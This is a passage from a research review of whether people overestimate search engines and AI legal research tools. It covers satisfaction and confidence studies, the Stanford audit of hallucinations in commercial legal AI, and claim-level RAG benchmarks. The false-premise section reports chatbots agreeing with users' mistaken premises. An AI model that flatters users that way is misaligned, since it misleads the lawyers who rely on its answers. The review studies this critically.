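|---|---|---|---|
| Text, easy | 81.6 | 13.8 | 22.3 |
| Text, hard | 70.6 | 13.8 | 20.3 |
| Web, easy | 84.0 | 15.3 | 23.3 |
| Web, hard | 75.6 | 13.8 | 22.3 |

Hard tasks lowered the scores by about ten points but had no significant effect on satisfaction. Across all 64 students, Hildreth found no significant correlation between how well they had searched and how satisfied they were. (With so few people, a correlation would have to reach about 0.25 to count as significant, so there may have been a weak one.)

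Hildreth's explanation was that searchers may judge their results by how easy the search was. Students who found the catalogue easier to use did tend to be more satisfied with their results (r = 0.60). But the students gave both ratings on one questionnaire, in one sitting, so a student in a good mood may have given high ratings throughout.

Students were randomly assigned to catalogues, which allows a better test of the explanation, and the results do not support it. Students with the web catalogue rated it significantly easier to use, but they were not significantly more satisfied with their results. They may have thought better of the catalogue itself, since 29 of the 32 web users were satisfied with their catalogue's ability to help them find books, compared with 21 of the 32 text users, though the average ratings did not differ significantly. An easy interface may therefore improve people's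 opinion of a tool but have little effect on their opinion of a particular search. Hildreth also reports that frequent web searchers were more satisfied than infrequent ones, but only three of the 64 students were infrequent web searchers.

It is also doubtful that these students overestimated anything. On the satisfaction scale, "satisfied" counted for 15 points and the middle answer for 10. Three of the four groups averaged a little under "satisfied", which seems about right for searches that scored between 71 and 82 out of 100. The scoring also ignored relevant books that a student had not found, so it did not measure recall. Hildreth's data are good evidence that satisfaction is insensitive to performance, but they only weakly support the claim that it is inflated.

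A more basic problem with using satisfaction to measure belief is that researchers can't subtract accuracy from it to calculate overestimation. A student who needs two books for an essay may be satisfied with finding two, while knowing that the library has twenty. In a study of library catalogues, Payne (1996) noticed that searchers' verdicts differed from the system's own measure of success, and suggested that many users had low expectations. They may have been comparing the new system with the library's existing catalogue, which returned only exact matches. Users with low expectations may be satisfied with a poor search without misjudging it.

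### Doctors and nurses who searched for evidence

Confidence is a better measure than satisfaction, because someone who is confident in an answer thinks it is right. Westbrook, Gosling and Coiera (2005), in *The Impact of an Online Evidence System on Confidence in Decision Making*, measured the confidence of 44 doctors and 31 clinical nurse consultants (senior specialist nurses). Each answered questions on eight clinical scenarios, searched an online system for evidence, and answered again, giving 600 pairs of answers. They rated their confidence in their answers and in the evidence they had found.

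*Clinician Search Behaviors May Be Influenced by Search Engine Design*, a later paper on what appears to be the same experiment, reports that the participants averaged 17 years of clinical experience and had 80 minutes to answer the eight questions in a university computer laboratory. One question was whether current evidence supports inserting tubes in the eardrums of a child with normal hearing, which it does not. The expected answer to at least two questions was that the evidence conflicts.

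In a companion paper, Westbrook and the same team report that searching raised the share of correct answers from 29% to 50%. Before searching, family doctors got 41% right, hospital doctors 35% and the nurses 17%. Afterwards the groups no longer differed significantly. But some answers changed from right to wrong, as well as from wrong to right. The same happened in a similar experiment, reported in *Impact of Web Searching and Social Feedback on Consumer Decision Making*, in which Lau and Coiera had 227 undergraduates use a search engine to answer six health questions.

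| Answer before and after searching | Clinicians, 2005 (600 answers) | Undergraduates, 2008 (928 answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Right, then right | 21% | 56.5% |
| Wrong, then right | 33% | 25.5% |
| Wrong, then wrong | 40% | 13.3% |
| Right, then wrong | 7% | 4.7% |

A quarter of the clinicians' initially correct answers were wrong by the end, and searching corrected fewer than half of the initially wrong ones. Other medical studies show smaller improvements with a similar loss of correct answers. In *Net Improvement of Correct Answers to Therapy Questions After PubMed Searches*, correct answers rose from 50% to about 60%, while about 9% of answers changed from right to wrong. *Impact of a Search Engine on Clinical Decisions* describes an earlier test in which 23 clinicians answered 46 questions and searching raised the number of correct answers from 18 to 19.

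Before they searched, the clinicians were confident or very confident in 56% of their correct answers and 34% of their incorrect ones. Sorting the answers only into confident and not confident gives an AUC of 0.61, which means their confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones a little better than chance. The doctors were significantly more confident in their wrong answers than the nurses were in theirs.

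After the search, clinicians with correct answers were still more confident in the evidence they had found than clinicians with incorrect ones. But among those who persisted with a wrong answer, more than half were confident or very confident in the evidence. If "persisted" covers all the answers that were wrong both times, then in at least one case in five a clinician finished with a wrong answer and was confident in the evidence for it. Clinicians who had not known the answer beforehand were equally confident in the evidence whether it had led them to a right or wrong answer. This group most resembles the people who use a research assistant, since they usually ask because they don't know the answer.

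These results do not establish an overestimation gap, for two reasons. First, "confident" is not a probability, so the 50% accuracy cannot be subtracted from it. Second, confidence in the evidence is different from confidence in the answer. A nurse may find a sound review, rightly trust it, and misread what it implies for the patient, without having overestimated the search system.

Lau and Coiera found a similar pattern in the students' answers. The share of correct answers rose from 61% before the search to 82% afterwards, but among the wrong answers, the share that students gave with confidence also rose, from 55% to 82%. This made the remaining mistakes harder to spot from a student's confidence. If both confidence percentages refer to the answers that were wrong at the time, confident errors still fell from about 21% of all answers before the search (0.39 × 0.55) to about 15% afterwards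 (0.18 × 0.82), because there were far fewer wrong answers.

*Can Emergency Medicine Residents Reliably Use the Internet to Answer Clinical Questions?* reports a worse result from an experiment with emergency medicine residents, who are doctors in specialist training. The residents could answer "unsure". With Google they got 59% right and 33% wrong, and were unsure about only 8%. Compared with their earlier test, the proportion of "unsure" answers fell and the proportion of wrong answers rose, because residents who would have admitted ignorance now gave an answer. The paper concludes that the internet seems to have given them "a false sense of security". An "unsure" option is a crude measure of belief, but it records a decision that matters in an emergency department, where a doctor who is unsure can ask a colleague.

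Some people keep their answer even after a search turns up material that contradicts it. Coiera attributed this to searchers giving more weight to what they already believe. In *Why the Web tells us what we already know* (2008), a news report on research into how people use search engines for health questions, he describes people who read the right material as still "stubborn to changing their views". This could explain why some people kept wrong answers after searching. It does not explain why clinicians who had no answer before searching were equally confident, since they had no earlier belief to defend. They probably lacked the knowledge to tell good evidence from bad.

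### Mistaking the internet's knowledge for one's own

Psychologists have found that searching also affects what searchers believe about themselves. People often cite this effect as evidence that users trust search tools too much.

In 2015 Matthew Fisher, Mariel Goddu and Frank Keil published nine experiments on how searching online affects people's confidence in their own knowledge. Participants first answered questions such as why there are leap years. Some had to look up the explanation online, and others were not allowed to. Those who had searched then gave higher ratings of their ability to explain unrelated subjects. According to the Real Good Center at the University of Florida, this happened even when the search had not produced a complete answer. Satisfaction with what they had learned therefore cannot fully explain the higher ratings.

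In the doctoral dissertation *One with the Cloud*, Adrian Ward (2013) argued that the speed of search engines leads people to mistake facts they looked up for facts they already knew. Getting a fact from a friend or a library takes effort, which makes it obvious that the fact came from elsewhere. Google often answers before people have finished searching their own memory, so they never find out that they couldn't have remembered. The answer looks familiar when it appears, and they conclude that they knew it all along.

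Ward tested this in eight experiments published in 2021, and *People attribute information they found online to their own memory* (Sanchez, 2022) describes each one. In the simplest, people answered ten general knowledge questions with or without Google, then rated their thinking, memory and ability to find information. The Google users got more questions right, but they also rated their memory higher.

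Another experiment measured accuracy properly. After the first quiz, participants saw the correct answers and predicted their score on a second quiz, which everyone would take without Google. Those who had used Google on the first quiz predicted higher scores than the others but did no better. Here the prediction and the result concerned the same test, but participants were predicting their own performance, and nobody asked them how often Google is right.

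Ward could also make the effect disappear. In one experiment, participants who had to write down their own answer before looking it up had less confidence in their abilities than those who looked it up straight away. In another, the search results took 25 seconds to appear, and participants were no more confident than people without Google. Participants who had used Google were also more likely than those Ward had sent to the relevant Wikipedia page to misremember a fact they had looked up as something they had known. Texas McCombs' *We’re Not as Smart as Google Makes Us Think We Are*, a summary from Ward's business school, quotes the conclusion that "we mistake the internet's knowledge for our own".

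Eliseev and Marsh (2023), in *Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability*, have since replicated the effect across four experiments. People who searched for explanations rated their ability to explain higher than people who read the same explanations without searching. But showing people a list of search results with short previews before they read was enough to raise their ratings. This suggests that glimpsing the content early makes it feel familiar later, whether or not the reader typed a query. Lew and Flanagin (2024) likewise attribute the effect to a "feeling of knowing", the sense that one knows something one can't recall at the moment. Searching for answers strengthened this feeling, and people who felt it more strongly also thought their memory was better and expected higher scores in future.

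Ward found no sign of the effect with easy questions. With hard ones, Google raised people's predictions of future scores but not all of their other ratings. *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians’ medical expertise*, a review that applies this research to doctors, lists six papers that found such an illusion and one that did not. On some of the questionnaires, a reasonable answer can also look like an illusion. Akgun and Toker (2025), in *Modeling Changes in Individuals’ Cognitive Self-Esteem With and Without Access to Search*, had 164 students rate themselves with and without access to search tools. The ratings were higher with access, but the scale includes the ability to find information, which a search engine really does improve. A higher rating of one's memory is more clearly mistaken.

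None of this has to involve overestimating the tool. Suppose a search engine leads to the right answer on eight questions out of ten, and the user could have answered four of them unaided. The user may know that the search engine is right about 80% of the time and still think, after seeing the answers, that they would have got seven right on their own. They would then overestimate their own accuracy by 30 percentage points without overestimating the tool's at all. They may even underrate the tool, since they are taking credit for three of its answers. According to the medical review, such an error can be fairly harmless when doctors will have the same resource at work, because their performance will then include its help.

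Users who overestimate their own knowledge could still, indirectly, come to trust the tool too much. If they think they already knew the subject, they may feel qualified to judge an answer at a glance and skip its sources. This is plausible, but these experiments didn't test it.

### When the system writes the answer

All these participants searched for documents and drew their own conclusions. An AI research assistant also reads the documents and writes the conclusion, so some of the findings probably apply to its users and others may not.

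The weak link between satisfaction and performance should also hold for AI assistants. An assistant is even easier to use than a web catalogue, because the user needs no search syntax and gets a finished text, and it is just as easy to use when it has missed the important documents. If Hildreth's comparison is a guide, this ease of use will improve people's general opinion of the assistant more than their opinion of each answer. Satisfaction ratings for AI answers therefore need the same caution as those for library searches.

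The clinicians' inability to tell good evidence from bad on questions they could not answer should also carry over to AI assistants, and may get worse. Someone reading search results sees several documents and may notice that they disagree. In the experiment by Westbrook and colleagues, the correct answer was sometimes that the evidence conflicted. If an assistant summarises only one side, its reader gets no sign of the disagreement. On the other hand, a searcher with a fixed opinion can choose to open only the documents that agree with it, while an assistant may include the contrary evidence in its answer. This could correct some of the beliefs that survived an ordinary search, unless the user's question presupposes the wrong answer.

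Errors are also easier to attribute with an AI assistant. If the assistant draws a wrong conclusion from a sound review, the error is the assistant's, and a user who believed the conclusion overestimated the assistant's reliability. In the 2005 experiment, clinicians drew their own conclusions, and could misread a sound review even when the search system had worked correctly. The experiment therefore could not separate their trust in the system from their trust in their own reading.

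The illusion of personal knowledge is the least certain to transfer to AI assistants. A deep-research program takes minutes, whereas a 25-second delay was enough to remove the effect in Ward's experiment. The user also receives an explanation that the program has plainly written, and in Eliseev and Marsh's experiments, people who only read explanations felt less knowledgeable than people who searched for them. But an AI answer at the top of a results page arrives as fast as a Google result, and many assistants list the pages they have found before they write, similar to the previews that were enough to produce the effect. The illusion could therefore be strong for one kind of assistant and absent for another.

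Written answers don't necessarily make people overconfident. *Speed and Accuracy of a Point of Care Web-Based Knowledge Resource* describes a trial in which 59 participants, nearly all of them clinicians or trainees, worked on two clinical scenarios. They used AskMayoExpert, which gives concise answers to common clinical questions, for one scenario and web resources of their own choice for the other. They were faster and more confident with AskMayoExpert. Their odds of answering correctly were also about six times as high, and they were less often confident when wrong. Experts had prepared these answers in advance, whereas an AI assistant composes its answer on the spot, so the trial doesn't show that AI tools have the same effect. Still, it means that a rise in confidence is not in itself a sign of overestimation. Heidi, a company that sells an AI evidence tool to clinicians, advertises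 it with a family doctor's statement that it increases his confidence in his treatment plans. Whether that confidence is justified depends on how often the tool's answers are right.

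## The Stanford audit of commercial legal research tools

Lawyers who buy AI research tools have mostly had to rely on the sellers' claims about accuracy. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested those claims. In spring 2024, their team from Stanford and Yale put 202 legal questions to three commercial tools and GPT-4, then checked every answer by hand. The best tool answered 65% of the questions accurately. These results are for the 2024 versions of the tools, which the companies have since revised.

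### What the companies promised

LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, have long dominated legal research in the United States. Both launched AI tools in late 2023, a few months after a New York lawyer made headlines by citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. They presented retrieval as the solution, since a program that answers from a legal database is less likely to invent things. LexisNexis opened Lexis+ AI to all its American customers that October and promised "hallucination-free" linked citations, as LawSites' *LexisNexis Rolls Out Lexis+ AI for General Availability, Promising Hallucination-Free Answers* (2023) reported. Wellen, in *How Lexis+ AI Delivers Hallucination-Free Linked Legal Citations*, described the citations as "100% hallucination-free". Casetext, which Thomson Reuters bought for $650 million, said its assistant CoCounsel "does not make up facts". Mike Dahn,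 head of Westlaw product management at Thomson Reuters, said in a podcast that retrieval "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero".

These claims used "hallucination" in different senses. LawSites' *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding that AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) printed Dahn's remark in context, which shows that he meant invented cases and statutes. Another Thomson Reuters executive defined hallucinations as "responses that sound plausible but are completely false", which would also cover a false account of a real case. The LexisNexis promise was narrower than either because it applied only to linked citations, and a link meant that the user could open the document. If the company could not match a citation to its own database, the citation appeared without a link.

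The promise therefore meant only that the linked documents exist. Magesh and colleagues point out that a tool could meet this standard by linking to *Brown v. Board of Education*, the school segregation case, in every answer. Lexis+ AI may not always have met even this standard, since they also cite a user's report from 2024 that it had cited cases decided in 2025. Wellen did write in the article that "our promise is not perfection" and that no AI tool could be completely accurate. But a lawyer who read only the title could easily have expected correct answers, though the company had promised only genuine documents.

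### How the researchers judged an answer

To test such claims, the researchers set their own criteria, judging each answer first on correctness. An answer was incorrect if it contained any false statement, a refusal if it declined to answer or said nothing relevant, and otherwise correct. They then judged the correct answers on groundedness, or whether the citations supported what the answer said. An answer was grounded if it cited valid sources for its main points, misgrounded if the sources it cited did not support them, and ungrounded if it left a main point without a citation.

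The two judgments together put each answer into one of three final categories. The paper illustrates them with imaginary replies to the question of whether the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage:

| Reply | Correctness | Groundedness | Final category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, citing *Obergefell v. Hodges*, which established the right | Correct | Grounded | Accurate |
| Yes, citing *Miranda v. Arizona*, which is about police questioning | Correct | Misgrounded | Hallucinated |
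| Yes, with no citation | Correct | Ungrounded | Incomplete |
| No | Incorrect | Not judged | Hallucinated |
| "I cannot answer that" | Refusal | Not judged | Incomplete |

Computer scientists usually call an answer grounded if it agrees with the documents the system retrieved. Magesh and colleagues also required those documents to be good authority for the question. If a tool accurately summarised a case from the wrong state, or one that a higher court had overruled, they counted the answer as a hallucination. This definition suits lawyers because they need law that applies to their case.

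Under the audit's grading scheme, one false sentence made a whole answer incorrect, even if that sentence did not matter to the question. An answer with no false statements counted as correct even if it left out something relevant. The audit therefore provides little evidence about whether users are right to believe that nothing is missing from an answer, the belief that misled the lawyers in the STAIRS test.

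### A real case and an imaginary judge

Researchers asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge whose name is an old joke among lawyers. The tool named *Luther v. Locke*, a 2010 decision from a federal court in Virginia, gave its citation and described the dispute. The case is real, so the citation met the company's definition of "hallucination-free".

Almost everything else about the answer was wrong. Judge Brinkema wrote the opinion. The answer's second sentence mentioned an appeal against a decision by a Judge Ellis, which was hard to reconcile with its claim that Wilgarten was the author. The opinion was not notable either, since it was unpublished and only one later decision outside the same litigation had cited it. The researchers suspect that the retriever chose it because the plaintiff's name was William Luther and the word "judge" appeared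 nine times in a short text. A lawyer who clicked the link to check that the case existed would have been reassured, and would have had to read the opinion or look for the judge's name to find the mistake.

Another answer from Lexis+ AI would have been harder to catch. When asked about abortion restrictions, the tool gave the "undue burden" test, which the Supreme Court had abandoned in 2022. It cited a case that was still good law and discussed the older decision behind the test. The list of citations showed a positive symbol from Shepard's, the LexisNexis service that tells lawyers whether later courts have overruled a case. The symbol was correct for the cited case, but the answer depended on the older decision.

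Westlaw's tool also sometimes stated rules from overruled cases without citing the cases, which made the statements harder to check. The researchers think the program may have written the statements first and added citations afterwards, leaving out any case that Westlaw had flagged as bad law. If so, a safeguard against citing bad cases left the statements that most needed checking without citations.

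### The questions and the scoring

The researchers wrote or adapted 162 of the 202 questions. They took 20 unchanged from a bar exam course and 20 from LegalBench, a public set of legal tests for language models.

| Type of question | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| General legal research | 80 | What are the four fair use factors? |
| Specific to a court or a period | 70 | Can a private litigant in the Eighth Circuit sue under Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act? |
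| False premise | 22 | Which case says that a pedestrian can steal sunlight from a solar panel? |
| Factual recall | 30 | In what year did the court decide a named case? |

The Stanford researchers preregistered their questions on 22 March 2024, recording them publicly before testing the tools. This kept them from selecting questions that the tools had already failed, although they had tried one beforehand, about the undue burden test. They later reworded a few questions, but leaving these out changes the commercial tools' hallucination rates by only one or two percentage points.

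The team then pasted each question by hand into a new conversation with each tool. Between 22 March and 22 April, it tested Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI, a Thomson Reuters tool that draws only on the company's practical guides for lawyers. In late May, it tested Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, which searches cases and statutes. GPT-4 had no documents to draw on, and the team instructed it to cite cases and not to hedge "unless absolutely necessary". Those instructions make its answers easier to compare with the others, but they probably also made answers such as "I don't know" less likely, so its results may be worse than a lawyer would get by using GPT-4 more carefully.

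Three people scored the answers. A fourth, who had only the written instructions and had not seen the others' labels, scored a random sample of 48 and gave the same final category in 85.4% of cases, or 41 of the 48. Some of this agreement would have come about by chance, so the researchers also report Cohen's kappa, which allows for it:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.77, which implies chance agreement of about 37%. On a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement, 0.77 is good for a task like this. Still, two people applying the same written rules disagreed on about one answer in seven.

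### How accurate the tools were

The counts in the article's appendix give these results. Some of the percentages differ by a point from those in its text.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 131 (65%) | 37 (18%) | 34 (17%) | 34 of 165 (21%) |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 85 (42%) | 51 (25%) | 66 (33%) | 66 of 151 (44%) |
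| Ask Practical Law AI | 40 (20%) | 128 (63%) | 34 (17%) | 34 of 74 (46%) |
| GPT-4 | 98 (49%) | 17 (8%) | 87 (43%) | 87 of 185 (47%) |

With 202 questions, the margin of error for the hallucination rate is about five percentage points for Lexis+ AI and six or seven for Westlaw. The difference between the two tools' rates is too large to be due to chance.

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI had the same hallucination rate over all questions, but Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers to most of them, often because its guides did not cover the question. Nearly half of the full answers it did give were hallucinated. Measured by the share of full answers that were hallucinated, neither of the Thomson Reuters tools was significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4, though both were built to search legal sources and GPT-4 answered without searching them.

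The last column is also the better one to compare with a user's belief. Of the 202 answers from Lexis+ AI, 37 were incomplete, mostly in ways a lawyer could see at once, because the tool had refused or had given no source. Of the other 165, 79% were accurate. If a lawyer looked at a full answer and put its chance of being right at 80%, that estimate would be almost exactly right. Comparing it with the headline accuracy of 65% would wrongly suggest an overestimate of 15 points.

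Westlaw's answers were also the longest. They averaged 350 words, against 219 for Lexis+ AI and 175 for Ask Practical Law AI, and a longer answer has more places to go wrong. A rough calculation shows how much this could explain. Suppose errors are independent and equally likely in every stretch of text. If a proportion h of answers with an average of w words contain an error, the expected proportion at a length of v words is

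$$1-(1-h)^{v/w}$$

For Lexis+ AI, h is 0.21 and w is 219. If its answers were as long as Westlaw's, at 350 words, its rate would rise to about 31%, well below Westlaw's 44%, so length could account for a little under half of the difference between the two tools. Length cannot explain the results for Ask Practical Law AI, whose answers were the shortest but whose rate was slightly higher than Westlaw's.

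The tools also tended to go wrong at different stages. The researchers attributed 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations at least partly to poor retrieval, compared with 20% of Westlaw's. Reasoning errors contributed to 61% of Westlaw's hallucinations and 28% of Lexis+ AI's, and a single hallucination could have several causes. Westlaw often found a relevant case and then misreported it. Its answers cited the Supreme Court's decision in *Robers v. United States* for the opposite of what the Court had held, and described the Nebraska Supreme Court as having reversed the US Supreme Court on a point of federal law, which no state court can do. Lawyers can catch such errors by reading the cited case, but this won't show them relevant cases that the tool failed to retrieve.

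Westlaw did surprisingly badly on some of the simplest questions, hallucinating on nine of 20 from LegalBench that asked for well-known rules, such as the fair use factors. GPT-4 hallucinated on one of these and Lexis+ AI on none. GPT-4 did far worse when the answer depended on particular documents, hallucinating on 16 of 20 questions about how one Supreme Court case had treated another. Lexis+ AI hallucinated on eight of these and Westlaw on five, though Westlaw gave incomplete answers to 13 more. The researchers warn that these groups of questions are too small for precise estimates. Still, the pattern makes sense, because retrieval has less to add when the rule already appears many times in a language model's training data.

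### Questions with a false premise

A user who is mistaken about the law may build the mistake into a question. Chatbots are known for agreeing with their users, and the user is unlikely to notice when a tool accepts the mistake. The audit's 22 false-premise questions tested whether the tools would accept such mistakes.

For ten of the questions, the researchers picked real cases at random, reversed what the court had held and asked for a case that supported the reversed version. Ten more asked for a case supporting something absurd, like the theft of sunlight. The last two were about Judge Wilgarten. A tool passed if it replied that it could find no such case, even if it did not explain the mistake, but a bare refusal did not count.

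GPT-4 answered 20 of the 22 questions accurately, and Lexis+ AI and Westlaw answered 16 each. Ask Practical Law AI answered only one accurately but also hallucinated only once, because nearly all its other answers were incomplete. Lexis+ AI hallucinated on both Wilgarten questions, while GPT-4 and Westlaw got both right. GPT-4 may have succeeded because it had no search results to draw on. A search engine usually returns something even when nothing relevant exists, which gives the language model material for a false answer.

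Ordinary legal questions caused the tools far more trouble than trick ones. Agreeing with the user contributed to 6% of the hallucinations from Lexis+ AI, 3% of those from Ask Practical Law AI and none of Westlaw's. The audit's best-known example gives a different impression, but it came from a trial run before the researchers had settled their questions, and it is not in the results. When asked why Justice Ginsburg had dissented in *Obergefell*, Ask Practical Law AI answered that she did so because of her views on international copyright. She had joined the majority, and the case had nothing to do with copyright.

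### Objections to the audit

The first version of the study, released in May 2024, did not include Westlaw's tool. It compared Lexis+ AI with Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI. Thomson Reuters said this was "not its intended use", since lawyers who need case law are supposed to use Westlaw. Greg Lambert, who runs knowledge services at the law firm Jackson Walker, asked Westlaw the Ginsburg question and got the right answer. Daniel Ho, a co-author of the study, replied that Thomson Reuters had refused three requests for access to Westlaw's tool. In 3 Geeks and Law Blog's *Reflections on the Stanford HAI Report on Legal AI Research Tools*, Lambert countered that the company had not yet given any university access. He accused the team of publishing early to pressure Thomson Reuters and of leaving the explanation until page nine.

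The comparison in the study's first version was unfair, but the researchers corrected it. Thomson Reuters gave them access within days, and they added Westlaw to the study at the end of May. Westlaw was accurate about twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI, but it also hallucinated about twice as often. LexisNexis disputed its own hallucination rate, saying in Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024) that its data showed "a much lower rate of hallucination". In its marketing article *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses at More Than Three*, LexisNexis used the first version's comparison to advertise more than three times the accuracy rate of its rival's product, and repeated the promise of hallucination-free links.

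Thomson Reuters then objected to the audit's questions. In the company's published reply, Dahn wrote that Westlaw's tool was about 90% accurate in internal tests "based on how our customers use it". Those tests used hundreds of real research questions. Two lawyers graded each answer, and a more senior lawyer settled disagreements. Dahn suspected that the audit found more errors because it included kinds of questions that Westlaw "very rarely or never" receives.

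Magesh and colleagues accept that their questions are not a typical sample. They chose hard ones because lawyers most need research when the law is unsettled, and because they wanted to test the companies' claim that retrieval had solved hallucination. Only the companies know what customers usually ask. These reasons justify using hard questions to show that hallucinations persist, but the resulting 33% should not be taken as the rate a Westlaw customer would have met in daily work.

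The published counts allow a partial check of Dahn's explanation. Removing the false-premise and factual-recall questions, which look least like ordinary legal research, leaves 150. On those, Westlaw's accuracy rises only from 42% to 45%, and its hallucination rate also rises, from 33% to 37%. Refusals do not explain the difference either, because Westlaw would reach only 67% on the full set even if every incomplete answer counted as accurate. For the company's figure and the researchers' figure both to be right, customers' questions must be much easier than even these 150, or the company's graders must have forgiven errors that the researchers did not. Thomson Reuters has not published its test data, so outsiders can't tell which.

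LexisNexis's objection about timing was stronger. In late April, just after the researchers finished testing Lexis+ AI, it released a second version of its retrieval system, which it said fixed many of the problems they found. The researchers say their results do not cover that version. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) adds that the study also predates LexisNexis's Protégé and the version of CoCounsel that Westlaw released in August 2025. Later tests of legal tools are therefore a better guide to current products. But a company can fix the specific answers a study criticised without improving the rest, so the researchers kept half of their data private for future tests.

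### Which errors matter

The dispute about strictness is harder to settle. Lambert complained that an answer with five points failed if even one was wrong, and LexisNexis said the researchers had taken "a wider position on what constitutes a hallucination". Both descriptions are fair. An answer that cites the wrong case for a true rule is less harmful than one that gets the rule wrong, but the hallucination rate counts them equally.

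Dahn (2024), in *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?*, would drop the word "hallucination" because many people take it to mean only fabrication, and customers may worry just as much about a real case that does not answer their question. That is close to the Stanford researchers' own view. But Dahn thinks wrong references in otherwise correct answers do little harm, since a lawyer who reads the cited case will easily see that it does not fit. He is also less worried about false statements inside a correct answer, because they often contradict the rest of it. He considers entirely wrong answers more dangerous but says they are rare.

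The researchers think that a real but irrelevant source may be more dangerous than an invented one. An invented case is easy to expose because a search for it finds nothing, but to expose a misgrounded citation, the user has to open the case, understand it and compare it with the answer. Dahn and the researchers agree about how to find the error but disagree about whether lawyers will do it. The audit provides no evidence on that question because it did not observe any lawyers using the tools.

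Dahn writes that even if errors fell to 1%, "100% of answers need to be checked". At that rate, a $100 check is worthwhile only if an undetected mistake would cost more than $10,000. That may be true of a court filing, but it is less likely for a first look at an unfamiliar subject. The researchers similarly complain that lawyers lose some of the time the tool was supposed to save if they must verify every statement.

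### Advertised accuracy is not what users believed

The audit is good evidence that the companies' marketing promised more than the tools delivered in 2024, but the difference is harder to express as a number. The "100%" from LexisNexis referred to whether linked documents exist, while the researchers' 65% referred to whether answers were right and properly supported, so subtracting one from the other would mix two standards. The 90% from Thomson Reuters is a figure for accuracy, but it comes from different questions and graders.

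None of this establishes what lawyers believed. They may have discounted the advertising, and the companies had given them some reason to. The home page of Westlaw's tool carried a notice that it could "occasionally produce inaccuracies". According to Dahn, lawyers who tried the tool before its release said they would never trust an AI answer without checking the sources, and most wanted it anyway. But that is a company's account of what some of its customers said before they had used the tool under deadline. By contrast, LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* mentions a sanctioned lawyer who told a court he had relied on the assurance from LexisNexis, but neither account shows what most users thought.

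LexisNexis has also changed its promises. It republished Wellen's article with "trustworthy" in the title instead of "hallucination-free", but kept the date of 3 May 2024. In August 2025, LexisNexis (2025) told users to verify every linked citation before relying on it. A month later, according to Fortune (2025), the company was calling its technology the "most equipped" to solve the problem. A lawyer's expectations may depend on which of these messages they saw, and on their own experience with the tool.

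In the audit, 56% of the full answers from Westlaw's tool were accurate. A lawyer who gave each of those answers a 90% chance of being accurate would have overestimated the tool's reliability by 34 percentage points, while one who gave each a 50% chance would have underestimated it by six. The researchers did not ask any users for such estimates, so the audit doesn't show which lawyer is more typical. Another researcher could collect them by showing lawyers the audit's answers, which are already graded and half of which are public, and asking how likely each one is to be right.

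## Later tests of legal research tools and the unit of error

In 2024, Magesh and colleagues found hallucination rates of 17% to 33%, counting a whole answer as a failure if it contained even one false sentence. Researchers who tested legal systems in 2025 and 2026 often counted smaller units, such as statements or citations, or gave each answer points. In one study, 1.2% of one system's statements were unsupported, while 48.3% of another's answers contained an unsupported statement. These figures differ partly because the systems and questions differ and partly because the units do. Nobody can tell whether a user overestimates a system's reliability without knowing which unit the user's estimate refers to.

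### Eight research systems and two laws

The most detailed recent figures come from systems that academics assembled for testing, not from products that lawyers can buy. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, August 2026) compared eight RAG systems, pairing two retrievers with four language models. The retrievers were BM25, which ranks passages by the words they share with the question, and E5, which compares their meaning with the question's. The models were Llama 3.1 8B and Mixtral 8x7B, which are small by current standards, along with GPT-4 and GPT-5. GPT-5, the newest, was about a year old when the paper appeared.

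Each system searched one law and passed ten passages to its model. The law was either the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, in English, or Luxembourg's civil code, in French. The 317 questions come from a companion paper, *Fine-grained Claim-level RAG Benchmark for Law* (2026). A program generated the questions and reference answers from the text of the two laws, and a legal expert reviewed them all.

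Software then split each system's answers into claims, the smallest statements that someone could check separately. A claim counted as unsupported if neither the reference answer nor any retrieved passage backed it up.

| System | GDPR: claims per answer | GDPR: claims unsupported | GDPR: answers with at least one | Civil code: claims per answer | Civil code: claims unsupported | Civil code: answers with at least one |
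|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 + Llama | 10.6 | 4.6% | 29.5% | 6.1 | 17.9% | 45.8% |
| BM25 + Mixtral | 10.1 | 3.4% | 20.1% | 6.4 | 16.4% | 41.1% |
| BM25 + GPT-4 | 13.5 | 2.9% | 30.9% | 6.9 | 4.1% | 15.5% |
| BM25 + GPT-5 | 17.9 | 1.5% | 20.1% | 7.5 | 1.2% | 8.3% |
| E5 + Llama | 9.2 | 9.5% | 48.3% | 5.7 | 11.2% | 32.1% |
| E5 + Mixtral | 6.0 | 4.7% | 21.5% | 4.0 | 4.7% | 13.7% |
| E5 + GPT-4 | 6.9 | 3.0% | 20.1% | 4.3 | 3.3% | 9.5% |
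| E5 + GPT-5 | 9.5 | 5.6% | 36.2% | 6.2 | 4.9% | 22.0% |

Systems can rank differently depending on whether errors are counted per claim or per answer. On the GDPR, 2.9% of the claims made by GPT-4 with BM25 were unsupported, against 4.7% for Mixtral with E5. But 30.9% of GPT-4's answers contained an unsupported claim, against 21.5% of Mixtral's, because GPT-4's answers were more than twice as long.

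These percentages are less reliable than their decimal places make them look. A legal expert who reviewed 968 claims extracted by the software accepted 838 of them, and the software was particularly poor at recognising contradictions. If it wrongly flagged one sound claim in a hundred, those errors would account for most of the 1.5% for GPT-5 with BM25.

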